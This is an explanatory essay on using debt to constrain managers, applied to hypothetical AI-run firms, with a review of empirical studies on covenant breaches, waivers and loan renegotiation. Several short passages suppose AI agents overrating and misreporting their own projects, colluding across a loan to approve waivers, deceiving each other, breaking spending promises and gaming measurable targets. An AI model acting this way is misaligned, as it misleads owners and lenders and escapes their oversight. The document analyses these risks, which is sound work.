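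An AI management might also keep its promises without the threat of penalties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists penalties such as confiscating an agent's assets, modifying it or destroying it, and finds them hard to design. It also considers agents that accept legal rules as binding in themselves. Such agents would pay Marlow's lenders because Marlow owes the money, but they could still do anything the contract allowed, including buying equipment to reduce a cash sweep.

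Some of the theory doesn't depend on the manager's fears. In Hart and Moore's model, no bonus that the owners could afford would persuade the manager to turn down a project. Debt works by making new investors refuse to fund bad projects, not by threatening the manager with dismissal. That should hold for a management with nothing to lose, as long as the cash actually leaves the firm and the lenders refuse.

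### Replacing an AI with a copy

Suppose Zwiebel's manager takes the bad project anyway and the company, with $30 million in hand, defaults on the $40 million it owes. Thomas and Wang treat the lender as entitled to whatever the company makes from then on, and assume that removing the manager costs the lender money. New managers would make $50 million in the second year, and the old one would make $44 million on average. If removal costs $5 million, the lender would get $45 million by replacing the manager, so it does. If removal costs $7 million, the lender would get only $43 million, so it keeps the manager. In that case the manager foresees that it will keep its job and takes the bad project despite the debt. The raider also foresees this and takes over at the start.

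The paper's title refers to the odd consequence that debt can constrain a less able manager but not a more able one. A manager with a 32% chance of a good project would make only $42.8 million in the second year. A lender facing the same $7 million cost would remove this manager, so the threat of removal works. The manager with a 35% chance is too able for the threat to be credible. *When Managers Can't Commit* (Wang, 2011) reaches the same result for managers whose hold on the company outsiders cannot fully break. By the same reasoning, lenders would tolerate a good deal of waste from an unusually capable AI management, because any substitute would earn them less.

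If the successor is a copy of the old management with the same instructions, it would also make $44 million on average, less the cost of the change. The lender would lose money on the change however little it costs, so its threat to replace the management disappears. The raider's threat disappears too if the raider would install the same model.

The lender therefore needs the right to install a different manager. If the waste came from an instruction to raise sales, the same model with a better instruction may be enough. If the model overrates its own projects whatever its instructions, the lender needs another model or a human. Rewriting instructions should cost much less than recruiting a chief executive, and in the example any removal cost up to $4 million makes debt binding for every manager in the 30–40% range. But replacing an AI manager could cost more than replacing a human if the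 firm's supplier contacts and past decisions are stored in the agents' memory in a form that only they can use.

The A-corp's secure digital certificate might help lenders remove an AI manager. Every act on the company's behalf would need this certificate, which the human owner would first grant to the AI manager. A loan contract could let the lenders have it reissued after a default, and the old agents would lose their authority immediately. Arbel and colleagues designed the certificate to show who acts for the company, so giving lenders this power would be a new use for it.

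### One model on both sides of the loan

Lenders check on borrowers because they lose money when borrowers waste it. If Marlow's bank uses AI agents to read accounts and answer waiver requests, and those agents run on the same model as Marlow's management, the agents might not protect the bank's owners, who still want their money back.

Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that agents acting for competing online vendors may learn to collude on prices or policies that harm consumers. A borrower's agent and a lender's agent could similarly harm shareholders by colluding on a waiver and a fee. But agents that share a model don't necessarily share a goal. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI trained to be helpful may aim to be the one helping its user, not just to see that the user gets help. Two copies with that kind of goal would be opponents if one worked for Marlow and the other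 for the bank.

Even then, the bank would lose an independent opinion. Suppose a model overlooks the flaw in one bad project out of five, and Marlow's agents propose a project because they have overlooked its flaw. A bank agent whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs would catch the flaw four times out of five, whereas one that makes the same mistakes would never catch it.

Marlow's agents could also describe the bank's position to another copy of the model and ask what fee it would accept. The bank could do the same with Marlow's position, so whichever side knew more about the other would have the advantage. A bank could avoid much of this by using a different model or having a person decide on waivers.

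### When bargaining costs almost nothing

Hart and Moore assume that a company cannot renegotiate with its creditors when a new project appears, for reasons that concern human investors. Large companies borrow from many small creditors. Each would rather let the others forgive part of the debt, and few have time to follow the company closely enough to vote sensibly on its plans. In the United States, a 1939 law also stops public bond contracts from letting a majority of bondholders reduce what the company owes to all of them. Hart and Moore cite a study of listed companies in severe financial trouble between 1978 and 1987, in which private attempts to renegotiate debt failed more than half the time, and more often when there were more creditors.

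AI agents could remove some of these obstacles. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents lower the cost of making deals so much that people can have a detailed agreement written for each case. An agent working for a small bondholder could read every report and vote on every request.

Hart and Moore worked out that if renegotiation were free, the best amount of debt would be enormous, so that the company needed its creditors' permission for each new investment. The creditors would agree whenever the project was worth its cost. Hart and Moore called this unrealistic for human lenders. It is more plausible if Marlow's agents can submit a proposal each morning and the lenders' agents can check it by noon. Lenders could also refuse more often, because considering a request would no longer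 take weeks of anyone's time.

Easy bargaining has the opposite effect once the money is gone. The lender with a $7 million removal cost concedes because $44 million is more than $43 million, and little might stop it except slow or expensive talks. Bolton and Scharfstein argue that having several creditors deters default because they are hard to settle with. That argument would lose its force if agents could settle with 50 lenders as easily as with one.

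The agents' promises are worth more if they have to ask before they spend. If a company owes $40 million, and would have $50 million without a bad project but only $30 million with it, a lender asked beforehand will refuse. After the project, the lender can only choose between two ways of recovering part of its money, and it will choose the one that does not punish the manager. A duty to ask first protects owners only if the debt is large enough for lenders to lose money on a bad project, since lenders who expect to be repaid anyway can approve it for a fee.

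Making deals easier to negotiate doesn't make promises more credible either. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* treats commitment as a separate problem and notes that agents may have a reason to deceive each other without it. Human societies often rely on an outside authority to enforce agreements, and a loan to an AI-run firm would need one too.

### A fast-growing AI-run firm

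Jensen expected debt to do little for a fast-growing company, which has no surplus to waste. Hart and Moore found that a company is best off with no short-term debt if it cannot pay for a new project out of its current earnings. Such debt would only add the risk that a sound company misses a payment and has to close. Long-term debt still has a use, but the best amount falls as the new projects become more profitable. A young AI-run firm with plenty of good projects should therefore have little debt, and almost nothing due soon.

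That exemption may not last as long for an AI-run firm. A firm that pays its managers no salaries and needs few staff could start producing surplus cash while still small. It could also raise a large sum by selling shares and hold that cash for years without going back to investors. The owners also need someone outside the management to judge whether the firm is still growing, because agents that overrate their own projects will report good opportunities long after these have run out.

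In Hart and Moore's model, each extra dollar that the existing business is certain to earn raises the optimal amount of long-term debt by a dollar. Owners of a maturing AI-run firm would therefore need to add debt regularly. If Zwiebel is right, the AI managers will not add it themselves unless they are in danger of removal.

### Why an AI may be easier to bind

When a human runs a company, lenders can see its accounts but not the manager's plans. An AI management can log every payment, instruction and message, and a loan contract can give lenders the right to read the log. Lenders could also test the same model in hundreds of simulated bad years before lending, which they cannot do with a human manager. But a log records only what the agents did in the situations they met. Arbel and colleagues note that nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internal workings and that two agents may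 behave alike while pursuing different goals.

Hart and Moore explain that a company's founders can't write "pay out all earnings" into its charter, because a court could not verify what the earnings were. Debt is a substitute because a court can verify whether a fixed sum was paid. If every dollar of an AI-run firm passes through accounts that outsiders can check, a clause requiring the firm to pay out a share of its actual earnings becomes easier to enforce, though a court would still struggle to decide whether a project was worth its cost.

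Owners can also have the bank make debt payments automatically, before the agents can touch the money. These payments don't depend on what the agents would lose in a default or how persuasive they are, but they can't recover money the agents have already spent.

Jensen thought that companies that reward middle managers with promotions become biased towards growth, because growth creates new posts. AI agents receive no salaries or promotions, which should weaken this bias. They also have no careers to protect, so they could close a failing unit without the resistance he expected from people, if nothing in their instructions depended on keeping it open. But Kolt warns that agents tend to achieve the goals owners can measure at the expense of those they can't, so agents rewarded for sales may keep a failing unit open as long as it still has sales.

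### What records and experiments could show

The arguments make different predictions, and some of them concern human-run firms whose records already exist.

- If lenders restrain managers mainly through the threat of replacement, spending should fall after a breach chiefly where the management changes or is in real danger of changing. If Hart and Moore's account matters more, it should fall wherever new money becomes hard to get, even if the same people stay.
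- If cheap renegotiation weakens debt, lenders who are well covered should waive terms readily and companies should spend more afterwards. Borrowers whose lenders stand to lose should get more refusals.
- AI agents that run simulated companies should guard against default more carefully when default ends their control than when a copy will carry on. If the two groups behave alike, the threat of replacement does little.
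- Agents free to choose their own debt should borrow little, or keep the proceeds, unless owners can remove them at some cost.
- A lending agent should miss more of a borrower's bad projects when both run on the same model. Giving the two agents opposed instructions would show whether shared goals or shared mistakes are responsible.
- Automatic payments should reduce the differences between models in how much surplus cash they keep. If large differences remain, some agents are probably spending the money before the payment date.

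## Studies of company records: what happens after a covenant is broken

In theory, lenders who gain control after a breach use it to make managers spend less. This is hard to test with company records because companies usually break covenants when business is going badly, and a company with falling sales would probably cut its spending even if it had no lenders.

### Comparing companies on either side of the limit

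*How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) compares companies just above and just below a covenant's limit. Suppose a loan requires a company to keep its net worth (assets minus liabilities) above $1 billion. A company with a net worth of $1.05 billion and one with $0.95 billion are in nearly the same financial condition, but only the second has given its lenders the right to call in the loan. If the second company then invests noticeably less, the lenders are the most likely reason. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else affecting investment changes abruptly at the same point.

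They studied nonfinancial US companies whose loans between 1994 and 2005 required a minimum net worth or a minimum current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities). Limits on debt relative to EBITDA, like Marlow's, were slightly more common, but contracts define "debt" in so many ways that an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has broken the limit. About a third of the companies broke their covenant, typically around halfway through the loan. Lenders had set the limits close to the companies' starting figures, so a fairly ordinary bad run could cause a breach.

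Companies in breach of a net worth test invested 4.4% of their capital (property, plant and equipment) each quarter, compared with 7.1% for other companies. That gap overstates the lenders' influence, because companies in breach also had weaker cash flow, more debt and poorer prospects. Chava and Roberts therefore compared each company with itself at other times, and allowed for its prospects, cash flow and distance from the limit. Investment still fell by about 1% of capital a quarter, or 13% of the normal level. A company with $100 million of plant and equipment would cut its quarterly spending from about $7.6 million to $6.6 million.

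Results from companies near a limit may not apply to those far past it, whose lenders may be much less patient. When Chava and Roberts looked only at quarters when a company was within 20% of its limit, they found that investment fell by 0.7 to 1% of capital, close to their estimate for all companies. This is somewhat reassuring, though both estimates come from companies that had accepted one of these two tests.

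The design also misses any effect covenants have on companies that never break them. Chava and Roberts cite a 2005 survey in which managers said they would rather avoid a breach by cutting investment than by manipulating their accounts. The 13% excludes any such cuts, because they came before a breach or prevented one.

### Were the breaches real?

Chava and Roberts inferred breaches by comparing the limits recorded in Dealscan, a database of loans, with each company's published accounts. But limits can change during a loan. One borrower, American Ecology, had to raise its current ratio from 0.75 to 1.2 over two years, and the researchers had to assume that the requirement rose in equal steps. They also found that 15% of the loans with a current ratio test and 7% of those with a net worth test seemed to be in breach in the quarter of signing. Lenders are unlikely to sign such a loan, so these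 cases are probably errors. Chava and Roberts left them out, but similar errors may remain among the later breaches.

False breaches would probably make the measured effect too small, because if a company has not broken its covenant, its lenders are not pressing it to cut spending. This does not hold if the errors are more common among companies whose investment was about to fall anyway.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, avoided the problem by using breaches that companies had reported in their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. An earlier draft with the same title (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) describes the method. A program searched for the word "covenant" near word fragments such as "waiv" and "viol". In a test on 1,000 annual reports, it found 94 of 105 real breaches but also flagged 117 false ones, so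 the researchers checked the text around every match by hand. Some of the draft's figures may have changed before publication.

Reported breaches may overrepresent serious cases, because a company that settles a problem quietly before the end of the quarter may not mention it. Nini and colleagues found public companies in breach in 6.9% of quarters, while Chava and Roberts found 14 to 15%. False breaches may explain some of the difference, but Nini and colleagues also included companies that had no such covenant to break, which lowers their rate.

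Nini and colleagues used a different method and also found that capital spending fell after a breach, so errors in the loan database are unlikely to explain this main result.

### Cash-rich companies cut the most

The average fall of 1% hides large differences between borrowers. Chava and Roberts divided the companies by their situation just before the loan began.

| Companies that cut more | Fall in quarterly investment, % of capital | Companies that cut less | Fall in quarterly investment, % of capital |
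|---|---|---|---|
| Cash holdings in the top third | 2.1 | Cash holdings in the bottom third | 0.2 |
| No earlier loans from the lender | 1.7 | At least three earlier loans | None (a rise of 0.2) |
| One lender | 2.3 | More than five lenders | 0.3 |
| No credit rating | 1.3 | Credit rating | 0.5 |

None of the changes on the right is distinguishable from zero. The difference between rated and unrated companies is the least certain of the four.

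The cash result matters most for Jensen's theory because spending fell most at the companies with the most money to waste, and Chava and Roberts saw this as support for the theory. The result is also evidence against the worry that lenders to cash-rich companies will feel safe and approve anything for a fee, although a company that has just broken a covenant may no longer look safe to its lenders.

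The result is inconclusive because a large bank balance isn't the same as free cash flow. A company may be saving for a project that is worth more than it costs, and its lenders may make it abandon that project too. Also, companies with little cash may have cut most of what they could before the breach.

Chava and Roberts explain the difference between single lenders and syndicates with Bolton and Scharfstein's argument that managers who owe money to many lenders have less to gain from misbehaving. On this view, a breach at such a company is less likely to be a sign of waste. A simpler possible explanation is that lenders in a syndicate have to agree on their demands before making them.

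A new AI-run firm would probably be unrated, have no history with its lender and borrow from one bank. Each of these features is associated with a larger cut after a covenant is broken, but the effects can't be added together, because the same small companies tend to have all three. The results come from human-run companies, but they suggest that lenders intervene most when they know little about the borrower.

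### What a waiver costs

Commercial lenders also told Chava and Roberts that, besides the usual higher rates and extra collateral, they demanded reports every month, or even every week, instead of every quarter. Some said they "advised" managers to spend less. In 2003 the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises obtained a waiver for two failed ratios and put off major remodelling of its restaurants while talks with its lenders continued.

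Some lenders restrict spending before any breach. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor control rights and firm investment policy*, found that 32% of loan agreements between banks and public companies explicitly limited capital spending. In the draft of their later paper, they compared loan terms for the same borrowers before and after a breach.

| Term | Before the breach | After the breach |
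|---|---|---|
| Average margin over the reference rate | 1.74 points | 2.13 points |
| Loans with collateral | 78% | 89% |
| Loans with a sweep | 77% | 95% |
| Loans with a cap on capital spending | 22% | 32% |
| Average cap, where both loans had one | $44 million | $30 million |
| Loans that restrict dividends | 89% | 89% |
| Average limit on debt to EBITDA, where both loans had one | 4.0 times | 4.4 times |

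The lenders relaxed the debt ratio to suit the company's weaker earnings, and in exchange took more control over its cash. A borrower that gets a waiver may therefore end up with less freedom than before. The sweeps in this comparison take money from events such as asset sales, new borrowing or insurance payments, so they don't necessarily take a share of yearly leftover cash as Marlow's does. The comparison also covers only 65 pairs of loans for sweeps and 28 for spending caps.

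Lenders can demand a lot in return for waiving a broken covenant. After Digital Generation Systems failed a debt test in September 2005, its lenders cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest margin by one percentage point and halved the capital spending it was allowed. They also tightened the limits on dividends and began checking the spending cap every quarter instead of every year. The company had not missed a payment, and its cash flow was strong the following year.

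### Where the cash goes

Nini and colleagues found that 10 to 20% of public companies outside finance reported a breach in any given year between 1996 and 2008. Most were not close to failing. The median company newly in breach had positive operating cash flow, and the median credit rating among those with one was BB, a level at which about 1% of companies miss a payment within a year. About 7% left the sample within a year because of financial trouble, compared with 3% of other companies. The gap narrows to between 1 and 1.5 percentage points after allowing for differences in the companies' condition at the time.

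These companies' total assets rose by 10% in the year before the breach and shrank by 6% in the year after it. Compared with similar companies that had not broken a covenant, they cut capital spending by about 0.9% of assets a year and spending on acquisitions by at least 1%.

The money saved went mostly to lenders. In the year after the breach, the companies' debt fell by at least 8% relative to that of similar companies. The share of their assets held in cash rose by about one percentage point. Dividends and share buybacks fell by an estimated 4 to 8%, but the estimates are imprecise and mostly indistinguishable from zero after allowing for the companies' condition. If Marlow followed this pattern after its breach, it would owe about $15 million less after a year than a similar company that had passed its test, and its owners would receive no more in dividends than before.

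Shareholders can still gain when a company repays a loan, even though the cash goes to the lenders. If the lenders were certain to be repaid, each dollar repaid leaves a dollar more of the company for its shareholders. If repayment was in doubt, part of the benefit goes to the lenders, because their remaining claim becomes safer.

Ersahin, Irani and Le (2019), in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, contrast companies that break covenants with the targets of activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes. The funds mostly choose mature companies with free cash flow, which then borrow more and pay larger dividends. Companies that break covenants are usually short of cash, and they borrow less and pay smaller dividends. The activists' targets fit Jensen's description much better. Studies of breaches can show that lenders make companies cut spending, but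 they provide little evidence about whether lenders would make a profitable company with too much cash pay it out, because such a company seldom breaks a covenant.

### Chief executives and directors

US law discourages lenders from running a borrower's business, since they can be liable for the consequences. But lenders can offer advice while the company is asking for a waiver, and the company has good reason to take it. For example, after the doughnut chain Krispy Kreme broke a covenant, its concessions to lenders included replacing its chief executive with a specialist in rescuing troubled companies.

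Nini and colleagues found that about 1.5% of the companies forced out their chief executive in each quarter of the year before a breach. The rate doubled to about 3% in the quarter of the breach and reached nearly 4% in the next. Over a full year, a breach raised the chance of a forced departure by 6.6 percentage points, or by 3.4 to 4 points after allowing for the company's performance. The timing also supports a link to the breach itself, because performance had been getting worse for at least a year beforehand while the rate of forced departures barely changed. These figures cover only the larger public companies in the S&P 1500 index.

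They also counted mentions of turnaround and restructuring firms in company filings and found a sharp rise just after a breach. This evidence is weaker because searching for a few exact phrases misses many cases, and searching for any mention of "restructuring" picks up many unrelated to lenders.

Lenders may also influence the board. Ersahin and colleagues, citing Ferreira and colleagues (2018), list the appointment of lender-friendly directors among the tools available after a breach. This could matter more at an AI-run firm than at Krispy Kreme. If human directors keep the right to replace the agents, a lender who can influence the choice of directors has a way to remove an AI management, whether or not the AI can be frightened.

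### Which plants lose

A fall in total investment doesn't show whether companies gave up good projects or bad ones. Chava and Roberts warned against assuming either, since cautious lenders may stop a profitable expansion as readily as a wasteful one.

Ersahin and colleagues studied covenant breaches using confidential US Census records, with about two million yearly observations of individual workplaces between 1996 and 2009. They called a line of business core if it made up more than a quarter of the company's payroll, and peripheral otherwise. After a breach, companies cut jobs in both, but the cuts were at least about twice as deep at workplaces in peripheral lines, which companies were also more likely to close.

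For manufacturers, the Census also records what each factory produces and what it uses, so the researchers could rank a company's factories by productivity. The less productive half lost about 11% of their jobs relative to similar factories at companies not in breach. In the more productive half, the researchers could detect no job losses once they allowed for the company's condition. Investment followed the same pattern. The cuts fell on factories in riskier industries, but almost entirely on the less productive ones. If lenders had cared only about their own safety, productive factories in those industries should have lost investment and staff too.

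The researchers then looked at workplaces the chief executive had recently opened or bought, and at workplaces near the chief executive's childhood home. A chief executive might protect either group for personal reasons, but both lost a lot of staff or money after a breach. An AI agent has no childhood home, but it may well favour projects it started.

These results are a partial answer to the objection that lenders cut good projects. But Ersahin and colleagues found the shift towards better plants only where the company's main lenders had experience in its industry. A bank that lends to Marlow would therefore need to know something about the pump industry, whether people or an AI manage the company.

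### Do owners end up better off?

Operating cash flow at the median company that broke a covenant rose from about 3% of assets in the quarter of the breach to 6% within a year. Companies often recover after a bad spell, so Nini and colleagues compared the companies in breach with others whose performance had dropped as much. The companies in breach still improved by 2 to 3% of assets more.

In the month a company reported a breach, its shares fell on average relative to shares of similar risk. Over the next two years they did better than such shares by about 0.45% a month, and after that the advantage faded. Beneish and Press had earlier estimated that a breach cost shareholders 1.2 to 2% of the value of their shares, but they measured only the days around the announcement. If investors had understood at once what lenders would do, most of the later gain should have come at the announcement,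 so either they were slow to understand it or the benchmark for risk is imperfect.

The gain is also an average, so some companies may have lost projects that would have paid off. These figures cannot show how much of the gain came from lenders limiting spending and how much came from a new chief executive running the company better.

### Careers and money

Whether these results apply to an AI-run firm depends on how the lenders got them. Forced departures work through a human manager's career, which an AI agent doesn't have.

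Firing chief executives cannot explain most of the fall in spending, however. Roughly one in ten chief executives was forced out within a year of a breach, a figure that includes the usual rate of forced departures. Capital spending fell by an average of 0.9% of assets across all companies in breach. If only the companies that fired their chief executives had cut spending, they would have had to cut it by about 9% of assets on average, but the average public company invests only 6%. The figures come from different groups of companies, so the calculation is rough, but many companies must have cut spending under the same chief executive. Fear of being fired may still have led some of those who stayed to cut spending, and none of the studies separates that fear from the effect of the new loan terms.

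A cut to a credit line constrains managers only by reducing the money they can spend. When Digital Generation Systems lost $10.5 million of its line, its managers could not spend that money, whatever they thought of their prospects. Early repayment has the same effect once the cash has left the firm. Either would also leave an AI management with less to spend.

A cap on capital spending is only partly like this, because the money may still be in the firm's account and the cap is a promise not to use it. If the AI managers break that promise, the lenders can declare another default, but that threat deters the managers only if they have something to lose. The lenders' informal advice is weaker still, since managers can ignore it if they don't mind being refused the next waiver.

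All of this evidence concerns maintenance covenants. Incurrence covenants, which Nini and colleagues note are usual in bonds, do not give lenders a chance to press for a new chief executive or a lower spending cap when earnings collapse. A limit on new debt still restrains an AI management that needs to borrow, but not one that can pay for its projects with cash it already holds.

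## Studies of loan records: how often terms are waived, changed or loosened

Lenders often demand new terms after a borrower breaks a covenant, but most changes to loans happen without any breach. The frequency of these changes matters to owners who use debt to get cash out of a company, because a promise may do little to restrain management if management can easily renegotiate it.

### How often loans change

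Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. They read each borrower's later filings until they found a change to the amount, the interest margin or the final due date. Three-quarters of the agreements changed in at least one of these ways before they fell due, as did over 90% of those written for more than a year. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years. Renegotiation changed the amount by $193 million on average, up or down, and the due date by 2.1 years.

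That study stopped at the first change and ignored changes that affected only covenants. *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts 2014), a later paper by one of the same researchers, follows 501 loans to 114 companies from signing to the end and counts every change, 1,773 in all. It reports that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or every nine months. This leaves out the 27% of loans that never changed, and the average is 3.5 when they are included. The nine-month figure also seems to fit the loans' planned length better than their actual length. The renegotiated loans were due to last four and a half years but lasted nearly seven on average, partly because lenders extended them. Five changes over seven years is about one every 16 months.

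Bidder, Crouzet and colleagues (2023) found a much lower rate in *Debt flexibility*, a Federal Reserve working paper revised in 2026. In records that the largest US banks give their regulator, 42% of loans had a change of interest rate or due date. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, counted only lasting changes to financial tests, such as a new limit on debt to EBITDA for the rest of the loan, and found them in 28.9% of loans.

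| Study | Loans covered | What counts as a change | Share of loans changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Sufi | 1,000 agreements, US public companies, 1996–2005 | First change to amount, margin or due date | 75%, or over 90% if longer than a year |
| Roberts | 501 loans to 114 US public companies, mostly 1994–2010 | Every change, including covenants | 73%, nearly five times each |
| Bidder and colleagues | 391,000 loans above $1 million from the largest US banks, 2012–2023 | Change to interest rate or due date | 42% |
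| Luneva | A random sample of loans to US public companies | Lasting change to a financial test | 28.9% |

The first two studies agree well, since both cover public companies that borrow large sums. The Federal Reserve data include many smaller companies, and about three-quarters of the loans come from a single bank. The terms changed on 37% of the single-bank loans, compared with 56% of syndicated ones. When a single-bank loan did change, the bank usually just moved the due date, often when the loan was close to ending.

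Bolton and Scharfstein's argument that a company finds it harder to settle with many lenders would imply the opposite. Bidder and colleagues found that having more lenders makes changes slightly less likely, but that the cost of monitoring matters more. A bank spends roughly the same amount checking on a small borrower as on a large one, so it watches large borrowers more closely and adjusts their loans as it learns more. They estimate that this explains about half the gap. Roberts and Sufi also found that the number of lenders had little to do with whether a loan changed, even though the terms they tracked often need every lender's consent. The need for unanimous consent therefore may not keep Marlow's repayment schedule fixed.

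If monitoring costs explain why small loans change less, a loan to an AI-run firm should be easier to change when the lender's software can read the firm's accounts at almost no cost. The lender would also notice bad news sooner, so the changes could loosen or tighten the terms.

### What sets off a change

A breach or a missed payment led to fewer than 18% of the changes to loan terms that Roberts and Sufi recorded. Roberts put the share below 28% even after including breaches that the borrower only expected. Borrowers started most of the talks, usually because they wanted to invest, borrow or reorganise in a way the contract did not allow.

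Good news prompted many of the changes. Companies whose assets had grown, or whose debt had shrunk relative to their assets, were more likely to get extra credit and a lower margin. Borrowers also got better terms when the economy was growing or when selling shares became cheaper. Few loans carry a large fee for early repayment, so a company that other lenders want can threaten to repay and borrow elsewhere. This is a problem for Jensen's theory, because a mature company with steady surplus cash is the sort of borrower that other lenders want, so its loan can restrict it no more than a competing lender would.

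Loans whose terms adjust automatically still get renegotiated. Many contracts have a pricing grid, a schedule that raises the margin when a measure such as debt to EBITDA gets worse. Without a grid, a borrower whose earnings have fallen has little reason to reopen its loan, because the old terms are better than any it could get now. But a grid can double the margin, and then the borrower has to ask for relief. Roberts and Sufi found that falling cash flow led to smaller loans and higher rates more often when the contract had a grid tied to cash flow.

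### The price of a waiver

In *Losing Control?*, Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023) read the filings of US public companies that had newly broken a covenant between 1997 and 2019. In over half the cases, the lenders waived the breach without raising the interest rate, cutting the credit line, demanding repayment or making the company sell assets or raise money.

Bidder and colleagues found that after a breach of a syndicated loan, the interest rate typically rose by 0.17 percentage points if the lenders waived the breach and by 0.43 points if they enforced their rights. When the terms of a loan with no recorded breach changed, the rate fell by 0.18 points on average. On Marlow's remaining $190 million, the two increases would cost $323,000 and $817,000 a year. A management with $5 million left over in a normal year could easily pay either.

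The cost of a breach can last longer than the loan. Freudenberg, Imbierowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Covenant Violations and Dynamic Loan Contracting*, compared successive loans to the same companies between 1996 and 2010. After a breach, the next loan had a margin 0.18 percentage points higher, and more covenants of the type the company had broken, with tighter limits. The researchers call the extra cost a stigma because the borrower's risk of default had usually returned to that of similar companies about 800 days after the breach, while the new loan came after 1,091 days on average. Some of the breaches may not have happened, because the researchers, like Chava and Roberts, inferred them from loan terms and accounts.

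The stigma seems to attach to the company. Changes of chief executive did not explain it, and borrowers could reduce it by keeping to the covenants in later loans. At an AI-run firm, the owners would probably still bear the stigma after replacing the agents that caused the breach. Agents that expect to be replaced before the next loan would have little reason to avoid the stigma.

Some borrowers pay much more to postpone a loan's due date. Goodwin's *Debt Download* (2026), a law firm's monthly newsletter on the loan market, described twelve extensions from the third quarter of 2026. For eight borrowers, the average margin rose from 3.57 to 5.02 percentage points, and lenders cut the amount these borrowers could freely borrow from 1.18 to 0.75 times EBITDA. The other four extended at a lower average margin and with slightly looser terms. The weaker borrowers did worse on both rate and covenants,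 so lenders do not seem to have loosened covenants in exchange for a higher rate.

Of the changes to loan terms, a switch to payment in kind matters most for free cash flow. The borrower adds interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so management keeps that money. Goodwin's newsletter reports an analysis of loans held by large private lenders in which 376 loans switched from cash interest to payment in kind in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 64 new loans that began that way. Some contracts already gave the borrower this option, so not every switch was a concession. The newsletter treats the switches as a sign of distress, and a company that can't afford its interest isn't holding on to surplus cash. Still, the switches show that lenders will give up cash interest when they think insisting on it would cost them more.

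### Why companies break fewer covenants

The share of US public companies that reported breaking a financial covenant fell by roughly 70% from 1997 to 2019. It was 18% in 2001 and around 5% a year from 2012 to 2019. Griffin and colleagues found that loans had also become looser. The average number of financial covenants per loan fell from about 2.75 in the late 1990s to just over 1.5 by 2016. Borrowers also started about three times as far from their tightest limit, relative to the normal variation in their results.

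One explanation is that lenders have lost control of their borrowers, and the other is that they gave up tests that mostly produced false alarms. To choose between them, Griffin and colleagues evaluated covenants like medical tests. They counted a breach as a true alarm if the lenders then demanded something substantial, such as a higher rate or early repayment, and as a false alarm if the lenders only waived it. If a company went bankrupt within a year without having reported a breach, they counted it as a missed problem.

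On this count, fewer false alarms explain 61% of the decline and fewer companies in trouble explain another 25%. The remaining 14% comes from covenants failing to flag companies that were in trouble. In Griffin and colleagues' summary of an earlier draft, the shares were about half, 30% and 15%, so the ranking is more certain than the exact figures.

Looser tests miss more troubled companies. Covenants caught about three-quarters of them up to 2011 and only about half afterwards. Creditors recovered roughly 10 cents less on the dollar from bankrupt companies that had reported no breach in the previous year. The total cost was small between 2012 and 2019, about 0.14% of all the money lent, because few companies failed. If 10% of borrowers went bankrupt, as risky companies have done only in the worst years, it would be about 0.75%. JPMorgan's analysts expect defaults on leveraged loans to rise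 from 1.96% in October 2026 to 4.5% in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Warns Leveraged-Loan Defaults Set to Double in 2027* (2026).

The idea that lenders lost control is partly right. Public companies became larger and safer over the period, and lenders replaced balance-sheet tests with cash-flow tests, which are better at spotting trouble. These changes, other visible changes in the loan market and the fall in distress together explain 68% of the decline. Griffin and colleagues attribute part of the rest, after 2012, to investors who had plenty of money to lend at low interest rates and worried less about risk.

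The method may also understate the loss of control. It counts a breach as a false alarm if the lenders took no action, even if a persuasive management talked them out of acting or they were too eager to keep a customer. Many of the alarms probably were false, though, because these borrowers had less debt and more cash than those whose lenders acted.

The study also measures trouble by what it costs lenders, so it counts a profitable company that wastes its surplus but never comes near bankruptcy as healthy, whether or not anything restrains it. Such companies are Jensen's main concern, and with fewer and looser covenant tests, their managers are less likely to face their lenders at all.

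### Loans without maintenance covenants

Covenant-lite loans have no maintenance covenant. A bank credit line that comes with one of these loans may have a "springing" covenant, which typically applies only once the borrower has drawn more than a set share of the line.

In January 2026, Goodwin described covenant-lite loans as "ubiquitous" among syndicated leveraged loans. It also cited a Bloomberg report that private lenders were agreeing to them more often because they were competing with cheap syndicated loans for the same borrowers.

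Lenders seem to recover less on covenant-lite loans after a default. InvestmentNews' *Private equity leans on weaker credit safeguards, Moody's says* gives long-term average recoveries of 64% for these loans and 75% for loans with strong covenants, with lower recent recoveries for both. It counts only seven strongly protected loans in a set of 31 resolved bankruptcies and 48 distressed exchanges (deals in which creditors accept less than the company owes). That count doesn't by itself show that covenants prevent defaults, because about nine in ten leveraged loans are covenant-lite, so most failures would be covenant-lite even if covenants had no effect.

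Lenders' willingness to accept loose terms can change quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, 57% of syndicated leveraged loans had documents that one research firm rated in its two weakest categories, up from 45% the quarter before. Goodwin reports that in October, as loan prices fell, only 24% of newly scored loans reached the market without investors getting some term tightened, down from 53% in September. Borrowers as a group can't have changed that much in a month, so much of the difference must come from how eager investors are to buy loans. This supports the view that easy money loosened covenants after 2012.

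An AI-run firm with a covenant-lite loan would still have to make its debt payments, but it would face no regular test that lets lenders question its plans while it can still pay.

### Sensible response or soft commitment

Borrowers and lenders may renegotiate often only because they learn things they could not have known at signing. Luneva's evidence favours this reading. She found that 42.6% of lasting changes to financial tests came when the borrower had broken no covenant, and that about 70% came within a year of signing. The changes tightened the tests more often than they loosened them, which is hard to explain if borrowers simply negotiate their way out of their commitments.

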